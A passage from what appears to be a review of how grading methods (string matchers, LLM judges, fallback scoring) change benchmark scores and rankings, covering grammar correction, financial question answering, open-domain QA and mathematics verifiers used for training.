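In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced part of this human work with LLM judges. They trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on corrected learner essays and collected 1,730 of its corrections that differed from the reference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 judged whether the reference or the model's correction was better, or whether both were equally valid. Their verdict was final if they agreed. Otherwise, two people with experience annotating grammar decided, without knowing which system had produced the correction.

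Experts judged 73.76% of the corrections to be at least as good as the reference. Converting the published percentages into counts shows how this figure breaks down.

| Verdict | Both judges agreed | People decided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's correction better | 534 | 82 | 616 |
| Equally valid | 237 | 423 | 660 |
| Reference better | 342 | 112 | 454 |
| Total | 1,113 | 617 | 1,730 |

The judges alone credited 771 of the 1,730 corrections (44.6%), and people credited another 505 (29.2%). People credited 82% of the corrections they saw, compared with 69% for the judges.

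The judges were not necessarily too strict. They had three possible verdicts, so they disagreed if one preferred the model's correction and the other found it and the reference equally valid, even though both verdicts would give the model credit. Such cases went to people, who most often chose "equally valid". With only pass and fail as options, the judges would probably have settled more cases and credited more than 44.6%.

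Nobody overturned the verdicts on which the judges agreed, so those 771 credits depend on the judges' accuracy. Labib and colleagues report 82% agreement between the LLM verdicts and human experts, with a kappa of 0.72. If 18% of the 771 credits were wrong and all of the agreed rejections were right, the overall figure would fall from 74% to about 66%, and most of the missed credit would remain.

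The 73.76% is a share of the corrections that differed from the reference, not of all the model's corrections. If another 3,000 corrections had matched, strict precision would be 3,000 out of 4,730, or 63%, and crediting 1,276 of the other 1,730 would raise it by 27 points to 90%. The increase would be smaller if more corrections had matched. The remaining 26% may include valid corrections that read less well than the reference, so it is not an error rate.

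Training raised GPT-4o's ERRANT F0.5 on the BEA development set from 0.459 to 0.660, but its score on IMPARA, a metric that uses no reference, rose only from 0.756 to 0.777. Labib and colleagues take the ERRANT gain as evidence that training is essential. Some of that gain may instead come from the model learning which valid correction the annotators tended to choose, which a strict scorer would reward, although IMPARA is itself biased toward small edits.

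### A judge trained to re-label rejected edits

Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built JELV (Judge of Edit-Level Validity) to assess edits that a reference doesn't contain. An edit is valid under its rubric if the result is grammatical, keeps the intended meaning and makes the sentence more fluent.

To test the judge, Zhan and colleagues assembled 2,797 pairs of sentences that differ by a single edit. Three experts labelled 1,118 pairs from CoNLL-14, and one expert labelled 844 revisions of student essays. The other 835 pairs came from the references of a fluency dataset, and Zhan and colleagues accepted them as valid without checking them. The full set is nearly balanced, with 1,459 valid pairs and 1,338 invalid ones, but only 624 of the 1,962 pairs that experts labelled are valid, or 32%.

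The judge passes each edit through three models. DeepSeek-V3 writes a one-sentence explanation and a verdict, GPT-4o reviews both and may change them, and Qwen-Max does the same and gives the final verdict. Each model's input includes the neighbouring sentences and two worked examples. Because the judge is expensive to run, Zhan and colleagues also used its verdicts on 12,416 other pairs to train a much smaller classifier based on DeBERTa, a language model with under a billion parameters.

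The published figures are enough to work out s and f for each grader.

| Grader | Precision | Right edits credited (s) | Wrong edits credited (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 69% | 90% | 19% |
| After GPT-4o's review | 84% | 83% | 7% |
| After Qwen-Max's review | 88% | 85% | 6% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 85% | 72% | 14% |

The reviews removed most of the false credit but also rejected a few valid edits. DeepSeek-V3 alone would have credited nearly a fifth of the wrong edits, so a benchmark that used only this first step would have graded rather leniently.

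The classifier's reported precision is almost as high as the full judge's, but the two were apparently measured on test sets with different shares of valid edits. The judge's precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with each other only if about 32% of its test edits were valid, which is the share among the expert-labelled pairs. The classifier's figures imply about 52%, which is the share in the whole set. If the classifier had the same error rates on a set with 32% valid edits, its precision would fall to about 71%.

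Zhan and colleagues then used the classifier for fallback scoring, re-labelling edits that a reference-based scorer called CLEME had counted as wrong.

They tested the resulting metric on SEEDA, a dataset of human ratings of 12 correction systems that *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) introduced. Researchers use it to check whether a metric ranks the systems as people do. On the social media essays, with people rating individual edits, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.644 for CLEME and 0.975 for the new metric. With two very fluent sets of human corrections added, it was −0.480 for CLEME and 0.974 for the new metric.

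Re-labelling can't explain all of this improvement. The final metric also changes the penalty for edits to text that was already correct, and it adds a fluency score from GPT-2, a small early language model:

final score = (1 − γ) × edit score + γ × fluency score.

Zhan and colleagues tuned γ, the weight on fluency, to maximise agreement with people on one group of essays, then tested on another. For the comparison that includes the fluent human corrections, the best γ was 1.00. This gives the edit score no weight, so the judge did not contribute to the rise from −0.480 to 0.974. For the 12 systems alone, the best γ was above 0.8. When Zhan and colleagues removed the re-labelling step from the full metric, agreement on individual sentences fell, so the step seems to help, though the headline correlations don't show how much.

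A judge also doesn't have to be large to correlate well with human ratings. *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2025) found that metrics based on BERT, a much older and smaller model, sometimes outperformed GPT-4 metrics on SEEDA.

A judge can also filter corrections before scoring begins. Zhan and colleagues had four LLMs propose alternative corrections for 38,692 sentences and kept those that the classifier accepted. In the larger part of the data, this filtering reduced the average from 11.5 corrections per sentence to 3.9. They used the expanded set for training, but the same method could add to a matcher's alias list, which people could then inspect.

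The retrained systems improved only slightly under M2, with the best one rising from 72.68 to 73.05. Under JELV's own metric it rose from 79.47 to 80.45, but that comparison is partly circular because the same classifier selected the training data and re-labelled the output.

### Which paraphrases a rubric accepts

Experts accepted 32% of the edits they labelled for JELV, while the judges and annotators in Labib and colleagues' study accepted 74%. The edits came from different sources, which accounts for some of the gap, and the graders were also answering different questions.

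Suppose a learner correctly writes "a big house" and a system changes it to "a large house". An annotator following Rozovskaya and Roth's instructions would leave "large" unchanged, so the edit would earn credit. A grader using Labib and colleagues' rubric would probably call the two versions equally valid, which would also earn credit. JELV's prompt explicitly rules the edit out, because a simple synonym swap is invalid unless it measurably improves clarity or fluency.

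A fact-update rubric, such as EditPropBench's, accepts any wording that states the new value. This doesn't really contradict JELV's rule, because the two tasks start from different texts. A grammar checker is often given words that are already right, and there is little reason to reward it for replacing them, whereas in a fact update the old wording is wrong by design. Changing "a small sample" to "a sample of modest size" is no improvement, but changing "a large sample" to the same phrase clearly is once the survey has only 90 households.

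A judge's error rates therefore depend on its rubric as well as on the model. Zhan and colleagues trace most of their judge's remaining disagreements with experts to subtle questions of fluency that even experts had to discuss, such as whether "foster" improves on "help build". A fact-update judge would not need to assess elegance, so it could avoid many of those errors. But it would have to detect a wrong number or a missing "not", and JELV's results give little indication of how well it would do that.

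### Scoring broader revisions

Grammar correction at least limits what a system should change. In *EDITEVAL*, Dwivedi-Yu, Schick and colleagues (2024) collected datasets for a wider range of editing tasks, including simplifying a passage, removing bias and adding new information. They found that common metrics often conflicted. Variants of BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, correlated above 0.97 with each other, as did variants of ROUGE, another overlap measure. Correlations between the two families were negative, from −0.29 to −0.10.

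One task in the benchmark removes a sentence from a Wikipedia passage and asks a model to restore the missing information from source documents. A program that returned the passage unchanged scored 33.6 on SARI, a metric that rewards adding, deleting and keeping the right words. The best of the eight models, all now old, scored 34.9. InstructGPT, which had the best average across all the tasks, scored 23.6. Because SARI gives so much credit for unchanged text, it can't show whether a model made the required change.

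*-PLUIE* (Lemesle, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) compared metrics with human preferences between automatically generated revisions of paragraphs from scientific papers. The preferences came from ParaReval, a dataset Jourdan and colleagues published in 2025. Five similarity metrics had kappas between −0.07 and 0.03, about the same as random choice. Two LLMs did better when asked to choose between the revisions directly, with kappas of 0.24 and 0.30.

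Lemesle and colleagues' own method asks an LLM a yes-or-no question and measures how strongly it favours "yes", without having it write an answer. The original question was whether two texts were paraphrases, and the two LLMs reached kappas of 0.15 and 0.17. When they asked instead whether the revision followed its instruction, kappa rose to 0.32 for both. Adding the reference revision to the prompt had far less effect, raising kappa only to 0.33 and 0.34.

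These kappas are much lower than the 0.72 that Labib and colleagues report, but choosing the better of two acceptable paragraphs is a matter of taste, while checking a correction usually isn't. Lemesle and colleagues also tested translations into a formal language for network rules, which leaves less room for rewording. On these translations, METEOR and BERTScore, two of the similarity metrics that had failed on scientific paragraphs, reached kappas of 0.37 and 0.40, and the best LLM-based score reached 0.44.

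## Identical answers scored under different rules

The grammar studies re-examined edits that a scorer had rejected. Other researchers have graded a full set of model outputs under two or more rules and compared the scores and rankings. Since the outputs stay the same, any difference comes from the grader.

These experiments use short-answer questions, not revised documents, but much of what they show applies to both. Rejecting "fifty per cent" where the reference has "50%" is the same error as rejecting "a sample of modest size", and rescues are calculated the same way whatever is being graded. The size of the effect doesn't transfer. Some short answers fail only because the model omitted a required tag or put the answer inside an explanation, which is probably rarer when the benchmark checks one sentence of a finished document. But a rewritten sentence can take more forms than a date or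 a name, and its judge also has to check that the outdated statement is gone.

### Twelve models on Indian financial regulation

Pall's comparison is the most detailed. It uses IndiaFinBench, a benchmark of 406 questions about texts from India's securities regulator and central bank. Each question comes with the passage needed to answer it. There are 174 questions that ask for a rule or threshold, 92 that require arithmetic, 78 about dates and the order of events, and 62 that ask whether two passages contradict each other.

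Twelve models answered every question. The matcher uses four tests: the 0.72 overlap threshold and the number comparison described earlier, an exact match after normalisation, and, on contradiction questions, a comparison of the opening "yes" or "no".

The judge was phi4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, from a different model family than any of the twelve. It graded all 4,128 answers to the other 344 questions, including those the matcher had credited. Its rubric allowed different formatting, paraphrase, extra working and rounding within 1%, but not a wrong number, threshold, date or name. Answers to the contradiction questions kept the matcher's scores.

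Strict scores ranged from 75.1% to 89.7%, judge-only scores from 87.2% to 94.8%, and fallback scores from 94.1% to 98.0%. The table gives counts for individual models, calculated from the published percentages. "Withdrawn" means that the matcher credited an answer but the judge rejected it.

| Model | Strict (rank) | Rescues | Withdrawn | Judge-only (rank) | Fallback (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
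| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% (1) | 28 | 28 | 89.7% (10) | 96.6% (8) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 83.7% (3) | 58 | 38 | 88.7% (11) | 98.0% (1) |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5% (5) | 66 | 18 | 93.3% (5) | 97.8% (3) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.8% (6) | 62 | 28 | 87.2% (12) | 94.1% (12) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% (10) | 83 | 7 | 94.8% (1) | 96.6% (8) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1% (12) | 93 | 23 | 92.4% (7) | 98.0% (1) |

Tied models share a rank here and the next places stay empty, so some ranks are higher numbers than the ones Pall prints.

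DeepSeek-R1-Distill's rank changed the most. It came last under string matching, but the judge credited 93 of the 99 open-ended answers that the matcher had rejected. Under fallback scoring, where the judge could only add credit, this raised the model to joint first with LLaMA-3.3-70B. When the judge could also remove credit, DeepSeek-R1-Distill lost credit for 23 matched answers and came joint seventh, while LLaMA-3.3-70B lost credit for 38 and fell to eleventh.

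Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The correlation between the strict and judge-only rankings was −0.273 (p = 0.39), so unrelated rankings would produce a value at least this far from zero 39% of the time. With only twelve models, this is not evidence that the two rankings are opposed, but they show no sign of agreeing either. The same calculation on the published scores gives about 0.04 between the strict and fallback rankings and 0.14 between judge-only and fallback. The fallback ranking therefore can't replace either of the others.

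Some of the reordering involves models that the benchmark barely separates. Under strict scoring, all twelve models got the same mark on 148 of the 406 questions, and the bottom seven were largely indistinguishable. Fallback scoring can only add credit, which narrows the differences between models, and only 16 questions separated first place from last under it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from tenth to first is harder to dismiss, because the model gained 76 credits from the switch to fallback scoring.

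### Checking the verdicts by hand

The matcher marked some correct answers wrong. To test the benchmark's reference answers, Pall had a second person answer 180 of the questions without seeing the references. The matcher rejected eight of that person's 44 numerical answers. A review found that all eight reached the same value or conclusion as the reference and differed only in details such as date format, units or how much working they showed.

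It is less clear whether the judge was right to credit so many answers. Across the twelve models, the published figures imply that phi4-mini credited 817 of the 905 open-ended answers that the matcher rejected, or 90%. In an earlier pilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash credited 78% of a very similar set. The two judges agreed on 79.9% of the 874 answers that both graded. If phi4-mini also credited about 90% of those answers, their kappa was about 0.26.

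Pall then read 174 answers on which the judges disagreed, and sided with Gemini on 57% and with phi4-mini on 43%. Gemini's lead was largest on numerical questions, where Pall sided with it on 44 of 68. Two acquaintances who knew neither the models' names nor the judges' verdicts read 62 of the same answers. The two agreed on 82% of them, with a kappa of 0.65, and the majority of all three readers sided with Gemini on 52%. Because one judge had to be right in every dispute, random guessing would have been about as accurate as either judge on these answers.

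Fourteen of the disputed answers came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill. The small judge had credited ten of them, and Pall rejected seven of those ten. The ten were sampled only because judges disagreed about them, so they are a poor guide to the other 83 rescues. Still, removing those seven credits and changing nothing else lowers the model's fallback score to 96.3%, which moves it from a tie for first place to joint ninth. Other models' rescues probably contain mistakes too, so ninth isn't its true rank.

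The hand-checking also had two gaps. The reader agreed with the graders on 89% of a control sample of 64 answers, which covered answers that both judges rejected, matched answers that phi4-mini accepted, and some contradiction questions. The sample had no category for answers that the matcher rejected but both judges credited, although most rescues are of this kind, or for the matched answers that phi4-mini rejected, of which there were about 236. The matcher may have wrongly credited those 236 answers, which would make the judge-only score closer to the truth, or phi4-mini may have wrongly rejected them, which would favor the fallback score.

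Some evidence on rescues comes from the pilot, where an audit of 28 of Gemini's verdicts found 25 correct. The other three all gave credit to wrong answers on multi-step calculations. In one, the model answered 19,000 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), but the reference answer was 33,000 crore.

A test of the rounding rule raises further doubts about phi4-mini. Pall reran the judge with the rounding tolerance cut from 1% to 0.1%, and then with no rounding allowed. A looser rule should not lower any score, yet eleven of the twelve models scored lower with 1% rounding than with none. LLaMA-3.3-70B dropped from 94.3% to 88.7%. The change in the prompt must have altered verdicts on answers unrelated to rounding. The correlation with the strict ranking was weak under all three versions (−0.32, −0.13 and −0.27), so that finding doesn't depend on the tolerance. However, the tolerance did affect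 individual ranks, and seven of the twelve models moved by at least four places.

### Answer length and output limits

Answer length doesn't explain which rejected answers the judge accepted. Pall found that the association between length and acceptance disappeared after adjusting for question type and model. Length had seemed a plausible reason for DeepSeek-R1-Distill's jump because the model tended to write out its working, which could have led the matcher to reject answers that the judge then accepted.

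In a sample of overturned answers, models wrote "365 days" for "three hundred and sixty-five days", put a calculation or a citation before the answer, or gave a shorter version, such as "Six months" for "Six months after completion of the open offer". Nobody counted how much of the shift each pattern accounts for. It is debatable whether the shorter version should count as correct, because a reader might want to know when the six months begin.

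The models also had different output limits, ranging from 200 to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no explicit limit. The software then saved only the first 200 to 500 characters of each answer. About 13% of the judged answers reached that cut-off, including 31% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. To see whether truncation had produced the reversal, Pall looked only at the 190 questions on which no model's answer reached the cut-off. DeepSeek-R1-Distill was still last under strict scoring, with 70.0%, and tied with four others for first under fallback scoring, with 98.4%.

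A second run collected new answers from eleven of the models, gave them all the same limit of 512 tokens, and saved their complete answers. Ten of the strict scores moved by at most 4.2 points, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill's rose by 10.6 points to 85.7%, which would place it second among the eleven. On at least one question, it wrote a full sentence and then repeated the answer in the first run, but wrote only "fifteen crore rupees" in the second. Five models had also moved to a different access route, and the company serving DeepSeek's model may have changed its set-up, so Pall doesn't settle on a cause.

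The comparison of scoring rules still holds for the original answers. But the reversal is so striking because the model ranked last under strict scoring, and that ranking was partly due to a single run.

### When a change of grader moves the scores

Older studies found even larger shifts and help explain them. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) re-graded twelve systems' answers to 301 questions from Natural Questions. The systems had answered without being given a passage that contained the answer. Two people judged each distinct answer, and a third settled their disagreements. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model and one of the twelve systems, also served as an LLM judge.

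| System | Exact match | LLM judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| EMDR², trained on the task | 53.2% | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| DPR, trained on the task | 45.9% | 55.1% | 58.8% |

Adding 64 sample questions and answers to InstructGPT's prompt raised its exact-match score by 21 points, but its accuracy as judged by people rose by only 4. The examples seem to have taught the model mainly how short an answer should be. A strict score can therefore rise a lot when a model learns the expected answer format but hardly any new facts.

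The three grading methods also ranked different systems first: EMDR² under exact matching, InstructGPT without examples in the prompt under the LLM judge, and InstructGPT with examples under human grading. Across all twelve systems, the judge's ranking was closer than the exact-match ranking to the human one, with a Kendall's tau (another rank correlation) of 0.75 versus 0.23.

The judge's mistake came from long answers with invented details. People rejected 86 of the answers that InstructGPT gave without examples, and the judge credited at least 30 of them, so its false-credit rate f was at least 35% for this system. Kamalloo and colleagues found only nine such mistakes when GPT-4 was the judge. The judge also missed many correct answers, crediting only 344 (70%) of the 493 that exact matching had rejected. These judges are old, and their error rates are a poor guide to those of current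 judges, but the reasons exact matching failed have not changed.

About half of the 493 answers had the same meaning as the reference but used different words. Another fifth were answers to questions that have several acceptable answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly. Another 15% were either more specific or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". A longer list of accepted wordings would include many of these answers.

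Kamalloo and colleagues tested that idea on CuratedTREC, an older set of questions whose references are search patterns that cover several phrasings. Human grading raised the scores of seven systems by 9.9 points on average, compared with 24 points for the twelve systems on Natural Questions. The ranking stayed the same, except that the two versions of InstructGPT swapped places. The two datasets also have different questions, so the patterns may not fully explain the smaller increase.

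*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) supports the same conclusion. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 scored 62% and Bing Chat 65% under string matching, while human graders gave both roughly 80%. On TriviaQA, where nearly all the answers are names, both scored about 82% under string matching and about 86% from human graders.

Accepting more names and allowing extra text fix different problems with strict string matching, and models differ in which fix they need. In *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*, El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues (2024) asked eight small models 8,920 questions about court cases and legislation and allowed them to decline. They scored the same answers with three string matchers and no LLM judge. The first matcher required the recorded name, the second also accepted its aliases, and the third accepted any answer that contained one of those names.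 With examples in the prompt, precision (the share of answered questions that a model got right) changed across the matchers as follows for two of the models.

| Model | Recorded name | Any alias | Contains a name or alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaulLM | 35.6% | 73.2% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.1% | 11.1% | 63.0% |

SaulLM gained most of its points from the aliases, so it often gave a bare name that differed from the recorded one. Mistral-7B gained almost nothing until the matcher allowed text around the answer, and then it rose from last place to third. SaulLM is a version of Mistral-7B with further training on legal documents, but the two models phrased their answers differently.

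Like the alias lists described earlier, the most tolerant matcher can accept a wrong answer because it contains the right words. For example, "the state of Louisiana, United States" is wrong when the correct answer is "United States", but it contains that phrase. El Hamdani and colleagues inspected such cases and added rules to catch them, so an unknown part of the 81.2% depends on how well those rules work.

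The scoring method can change measured accuracy substantially even on multiple-choice questions, which leave almost no room for paraphrase. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) gave 36 models 15 sets of questions and asked them to end each reply with "Final answer:" and the answer. They compared a matcher's verdicts with those of a large LLM judge, which agreed with people on 97.5% of 3,212 checks. On multiple-choice questions, the matcher understated accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen-3 4B and 23.8 points for Qwen-3 32B, and the larger model fell an average of about 18 places in the ranking.

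The matcher took away points either because it couldn't find an answer in a reply or because it found one and marked it wrong. Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points on mathematics, 29.0 of them from answers the matcher couldn't find. For Gemma-3 27B on questions about a passage, the matcher found nearly every answer but still took away 28.7 points, often because the answer was wordy.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the large judge and tried using it as a fallback, only when the matcher couldn't find an answer. The table shows how often each method agreed with the large judge's labels.

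| Type of question | Matcher alone | Small judge for unreadable answers | Small judge for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Answer in a passage | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

The limited fallback achieved about 14% of the possible improvement on passage questions and 39% on mathematics. A revision benchmark that called its judge only when it couldn't locate the edited sentence would probably have the same problem, since most paraphrases appear in the expected place and so wouldn't trigger the judge.

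### When little changes

In two benchmarks, scores barely changed under a second grading method. In *ReCoQA*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about property in Chinese cities, such as which school is nearest to a housing complex. Nearly all the answers are names, numbers or lists taken from a database or a mapping service. They graded four models by exact match and then with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the judge. The judge's scores differed from the exact-match scores by 0.03 to 0.31 points and were lower for three of the four models.

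The test set has about 2,900 questions, so the 0.31-point difference means the graders disagreed on at least nine answers. They may have disagreed on many more, with most of the differences cancelling out. The judge erred in both directions. It rejected correct lists because the items came in a different order, and it accepted a list of items when a question asked "how many" and required a number. Zhang and colleagues concluded that exact match was the most reliable metric for their data. That seems right for answers copied from a database, where exact match misses few correct answers and a judge mostly adds errors.

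*LORAXBENCH* (Aji and Cohn, 2025) compared two graders on factual questions in Indonesian and other languages of Indonesia. The first was a string matcher that gave credit if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the response, so long answers could still get credit. The second was Gemini 2.5 Flash, also one of the models under test, which rated the same responses from 1 to 5. Scores from the two graders showed a similar trend across languages and models.

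This comparison is more useful for rankings than for score levels, because Aji and Cohn divided the judge's rating by five, so a completely wrong answer still scored 0.2. They also question whether an LLM can judge reliably in languages with little written material online. If it can't, the similar trends are weak evidence that either grader is right.

A large shift is therefore most likely when answers can be worded many ways, the matcher accepts few of those wordings, and some models ignore the expected format. Revised sentences can almost by definition be worded many ways, and the matcher usually accepts few of them. Format matters most for rankings because models in these studies strayed from it to very different degrees, even within one family. If every model strayed equally, all the scores would be too low but their order would hold.

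### Usable output and correct substance

A low strict score on a correct answer is sometimes justified. Pall points out that a compliance system which reads model output with a fixed program would fail on the 93 DeepSeek-R1-Distill answers that only the judge accepted. Anyone building such a system needs the strict score because it records those failures. Similarly, in editing, if a contract defines the term "Small Sample", a model that writes "a sample of modest size" has broken the contract's wording, and a judge that accepts the paraphrase hides the fault. For someone updating a survey report, however, the paraphrase is fine and the strict score is misleading.

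A strict score measures usable output only if the matcher resembles the program that will read that output. A real compliance system is unlikely to accept an answer because 72% of the words overlap, and a system that looks for the last number in a reply might handle many answers that Pall's matcher rejected. The prompt also has to ask for the format that the score rewards. IndiaFinBench's general instructions asked for only the answer, but its numerical questions asked for calculation steps and units, so a model could lose strict credit by following the more specific instruction.

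The judge-only score estimates how often the substance is right, and its accuracy depends on the judge. The fallback score doesn't cleanly measure either correctness or whether a fixed program could use the answers, because it includes rescued answers that such a program couldn't use and matched answers that the judge considers wrong. Pall reports it to show the effect of one-way credit and treats the strict and judge-only scores as the main results. Publishing both main scores lets readers choose the one that fits their purpose, and the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the grader.

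MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes a narrower way to use a judge. MedVision is a benchmark in which models measure tumours, angles and distances in medical images, and its published scores count only answers inside a specified pair of tags. In a second report, a language model searches each response for an answer written some other way. This model isn't given the image or the correct value, so it can't credit an answer for sounding right. It has to quote the sentence containing the answer. A program then finds that quotation in the original response and reads the number from it, so the language model can't supply its own number. Answers the matcher had already found don't change.

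Across 18 models, the matcher had rejected 23.0% of the responses on tumour measurement, and the second reading raised what the documentation calls "success" from 77.0% to 89.7%. Since 77.0% is exactly 100% minus the rejection rate, "success" here means that a response contains a readable answer, whether or not the measurement is right. Llama-3.2-11B's success rate rose from 14.5% to 97.9%, so nearly all of the responses the matcher rejected did contain an answer. This increase doesn't show how well the model measures tumours, which requires recomputing the ordinary accuracy metrics on the recovered answers.

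MedVision also has the language model reread the responses that the matcher could already parse, which checks the model's reliability without human labour. According to the documentation, repeated runs produce different output even on identical hardware, so users should keep and publish the saved verdicts instead of expecting to reproduce them.

A revision benchmark could use part of this design. The judge would quote the sentence that states the new sample size, and a program would confirm that the sentence is in the document and contains "90". This would stop the judge from crediting a number that the model never wrote. A person or a model would still have to decide whether "a sample of modest size" means the same as "a small sample".

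## Fallback grading in mathematics and web-agent benchmarks

A fallback judge's error rates are easier to measure in mathematics than in prose. Most problems have one answer, and two expressions are either equal or not, so people rarely disagree about whether a rejected answer was correct. Strict matchers still reject some correct answers, such as 45° when the reference answer is π/4.

### How accurate the two graders are

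In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical datasets and collected 8,000 answers from four models. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference and labelled it right or wrong. In a separate check of 1,000 answers, its labels agreed with those of two people (kappa = 0.93).

They then ran three matchers on the answers of the strongest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The matcher in verl, a training toolkit, mainly compares strings. Qwen-Math and Hugging Face's Math-Verify can also interpret mathematical notation. All three had a precision of about 99% or higher, meaning that nearly all the answers they credited were right. The table gives their recall, the share of right answers that they credited.

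| Matcher | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% |

Skywork-OR1 is the hardest of the four. On a fifth dataset, of science questions, recall fell to between 35% and 58%.

Math-Verify's recall also fell as the models improved. It credited about 92% of the right answers from the two DeepSeek models, which reason at length, and a larger share from the two weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to problems with complicated answers, which only strong models solve and which a matcher is most likely to misread. Strict matching therefore understates the scores of strong models most, which narrows the gaps between models, as a lenient judge also does.

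Because answers accepted by the matchers were so reliably correct, Huang and colleagues compared the judges on answers that Math-Verify had rejected, as in fallback scoring. Including the easier answers it had accepted would have hidden differences between the judges. On all the DeepscaleR answers, recall was 94% for Qwen2.5-7B and 97% for general-verifier, a small model trained to check answers. On the rejected answers alone, recall was 59% and 80%, respectively.

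The first two columns of figures below are averages over the rejected answers in all four datasets. The last two show how the matcher and judge performed together on Skywork-OR1.

| Judge | Precision, rejected answers | Recall, rejected answers | Combined precision | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Math-Verify alone) | – | – | 98.8% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 49% | 95.4% | 90.3% |
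| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79% | 59% | 97.6% | 91.9% |
| xVerify-3B (trained) | 90% | 78% | 98.9% | 95.8% |
| general-verifier (trained) | 90% | 86% | 98.0% | 97.6% |

Huang and colleagues summarise the combined system's precision as over 98%. This fits most of their results, but on Skywork-OR1 precision fell to about 95% with the three smallest untrained judges.

The rescues are less precise than the total because they come from a pool of mostly wrong answers. Huang and colleagues included a coin flip as a baseline, and its precision on that pool was 17%, so about one in six of the rejected answers was correct. Given that share, the published figures imply that the 7B DeepSeek judge credited about 3% of the wrong answers it graded and general-verifier about 2%. These rates are low, even though about a fifth of the 7B judge's rescues were wrong.

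In mathematics, the combined precision stays high mainly because most of the credits come from the matcher. In EditPropBench, 295 of the best model's 325 credits on hard sentences came from the judge, so the precision of the total is close to that of the judge's credits alone, and the high figure from mathematics doesn't apply.

Fallback scoring also has a clear advantage over judge-only scoring here. The smallest DeepSeek judge, grading alone, recognised only 72% to 78% of correct answers, partly because it overthought easy cases. With Math-Verify grading first and the judge grading only the answers it rejected, combined recall was 90% to 98%. Using the matcher to compensate for a weak judge is safe only because the matcher almost never accepts a wrong answer.

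GPT-4o's labels limit the precision of these results. Math-Verify missed only about 5% of the correct answers on the easier datasets, and GPT-4o disagreed with the human labellers on a few percent of answers, so some of the apparent misses may be labelling errors.

### Answers chosen because they are hard to check

The same graders did much worse on a harder set of problems. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used 250 problems that other researchers had selected because their answers are hard to verify, and collected 750 answers from three models. The published accuracy figures imply that about 51% of the answers were right. The last column, calculated from the same figures, gives the score each grader would have reported.

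| Grader | Right answers credited | Wrong answers credited | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl's basic matcher | 10.1% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Math-Verify, called directly | 38.6% | 1.6% | 21% |
| Math-Verify, as set up in verl | 68.4% | 0.0% | 35% |
| general-verifier (judge) | 49.5% | 6.3% | 29% |

Two ways of running Math-Verify produced scores 14 points apart on identical answers, so a benchmark description that names the tool but not how it was run omits information needed to interpret the scores.

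The judge, general-verifier, did worse than the better matcher on both kinds of error, although it had found 86% of the missed answers in Huang and colleagues' test. Its earlier results were therefore a poor guide to this one. A language model is also not always the more flexible grader, since a good set of rules recognised more right answers here.

### Training a model against the combined grade

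Developers also use these graders for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and each update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When the matcher can't parse a correct answer, the model loses credit and learns to avoid that answer.

Huang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model under different graders and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. Before training, it averaged 41.0. Training with Math-Verify alone raised the average to 55.0. Adding the smallest DeepSeek model as a fallback judge raised it to 57.3 and increased training time by about 26%. With some other judges, including one that had been more accurate on the labelled answers, the reward rose without a matching rise in actual correctness.

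On science questions, where Math-Verify recognised only 47% of right answers, a fallback judge improved the trained model's result by 3.6 points. That is about seven of the 198 questions in the test, GPQA-Diamond. Each result also comes from the best checkpoint of its run, which makes small differences less certain.

If a developer trains a revision model against the judge that a benchmark uses, the judge's earlier error rates may no longer hold, and the benchmark's maintainers need new human labels for that model's outputs.

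Tao and colleagues combined a matcher with a model but gave the model less influence over the grade. They used a reward model, which assigns a number instead of a verdict. Used alone with a low pass mark, it accepted 91.7% of the right answers in the 750-answer test, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. They therefore used it only to rank answers within two groups, those that the matcher accepted and those that it rejected. A rejected answer receives a reward between −α and α, and an accepted one between 1 − β and 1 + β. When α and β are small, every accepted answer receives a higher reward than any rejected one.

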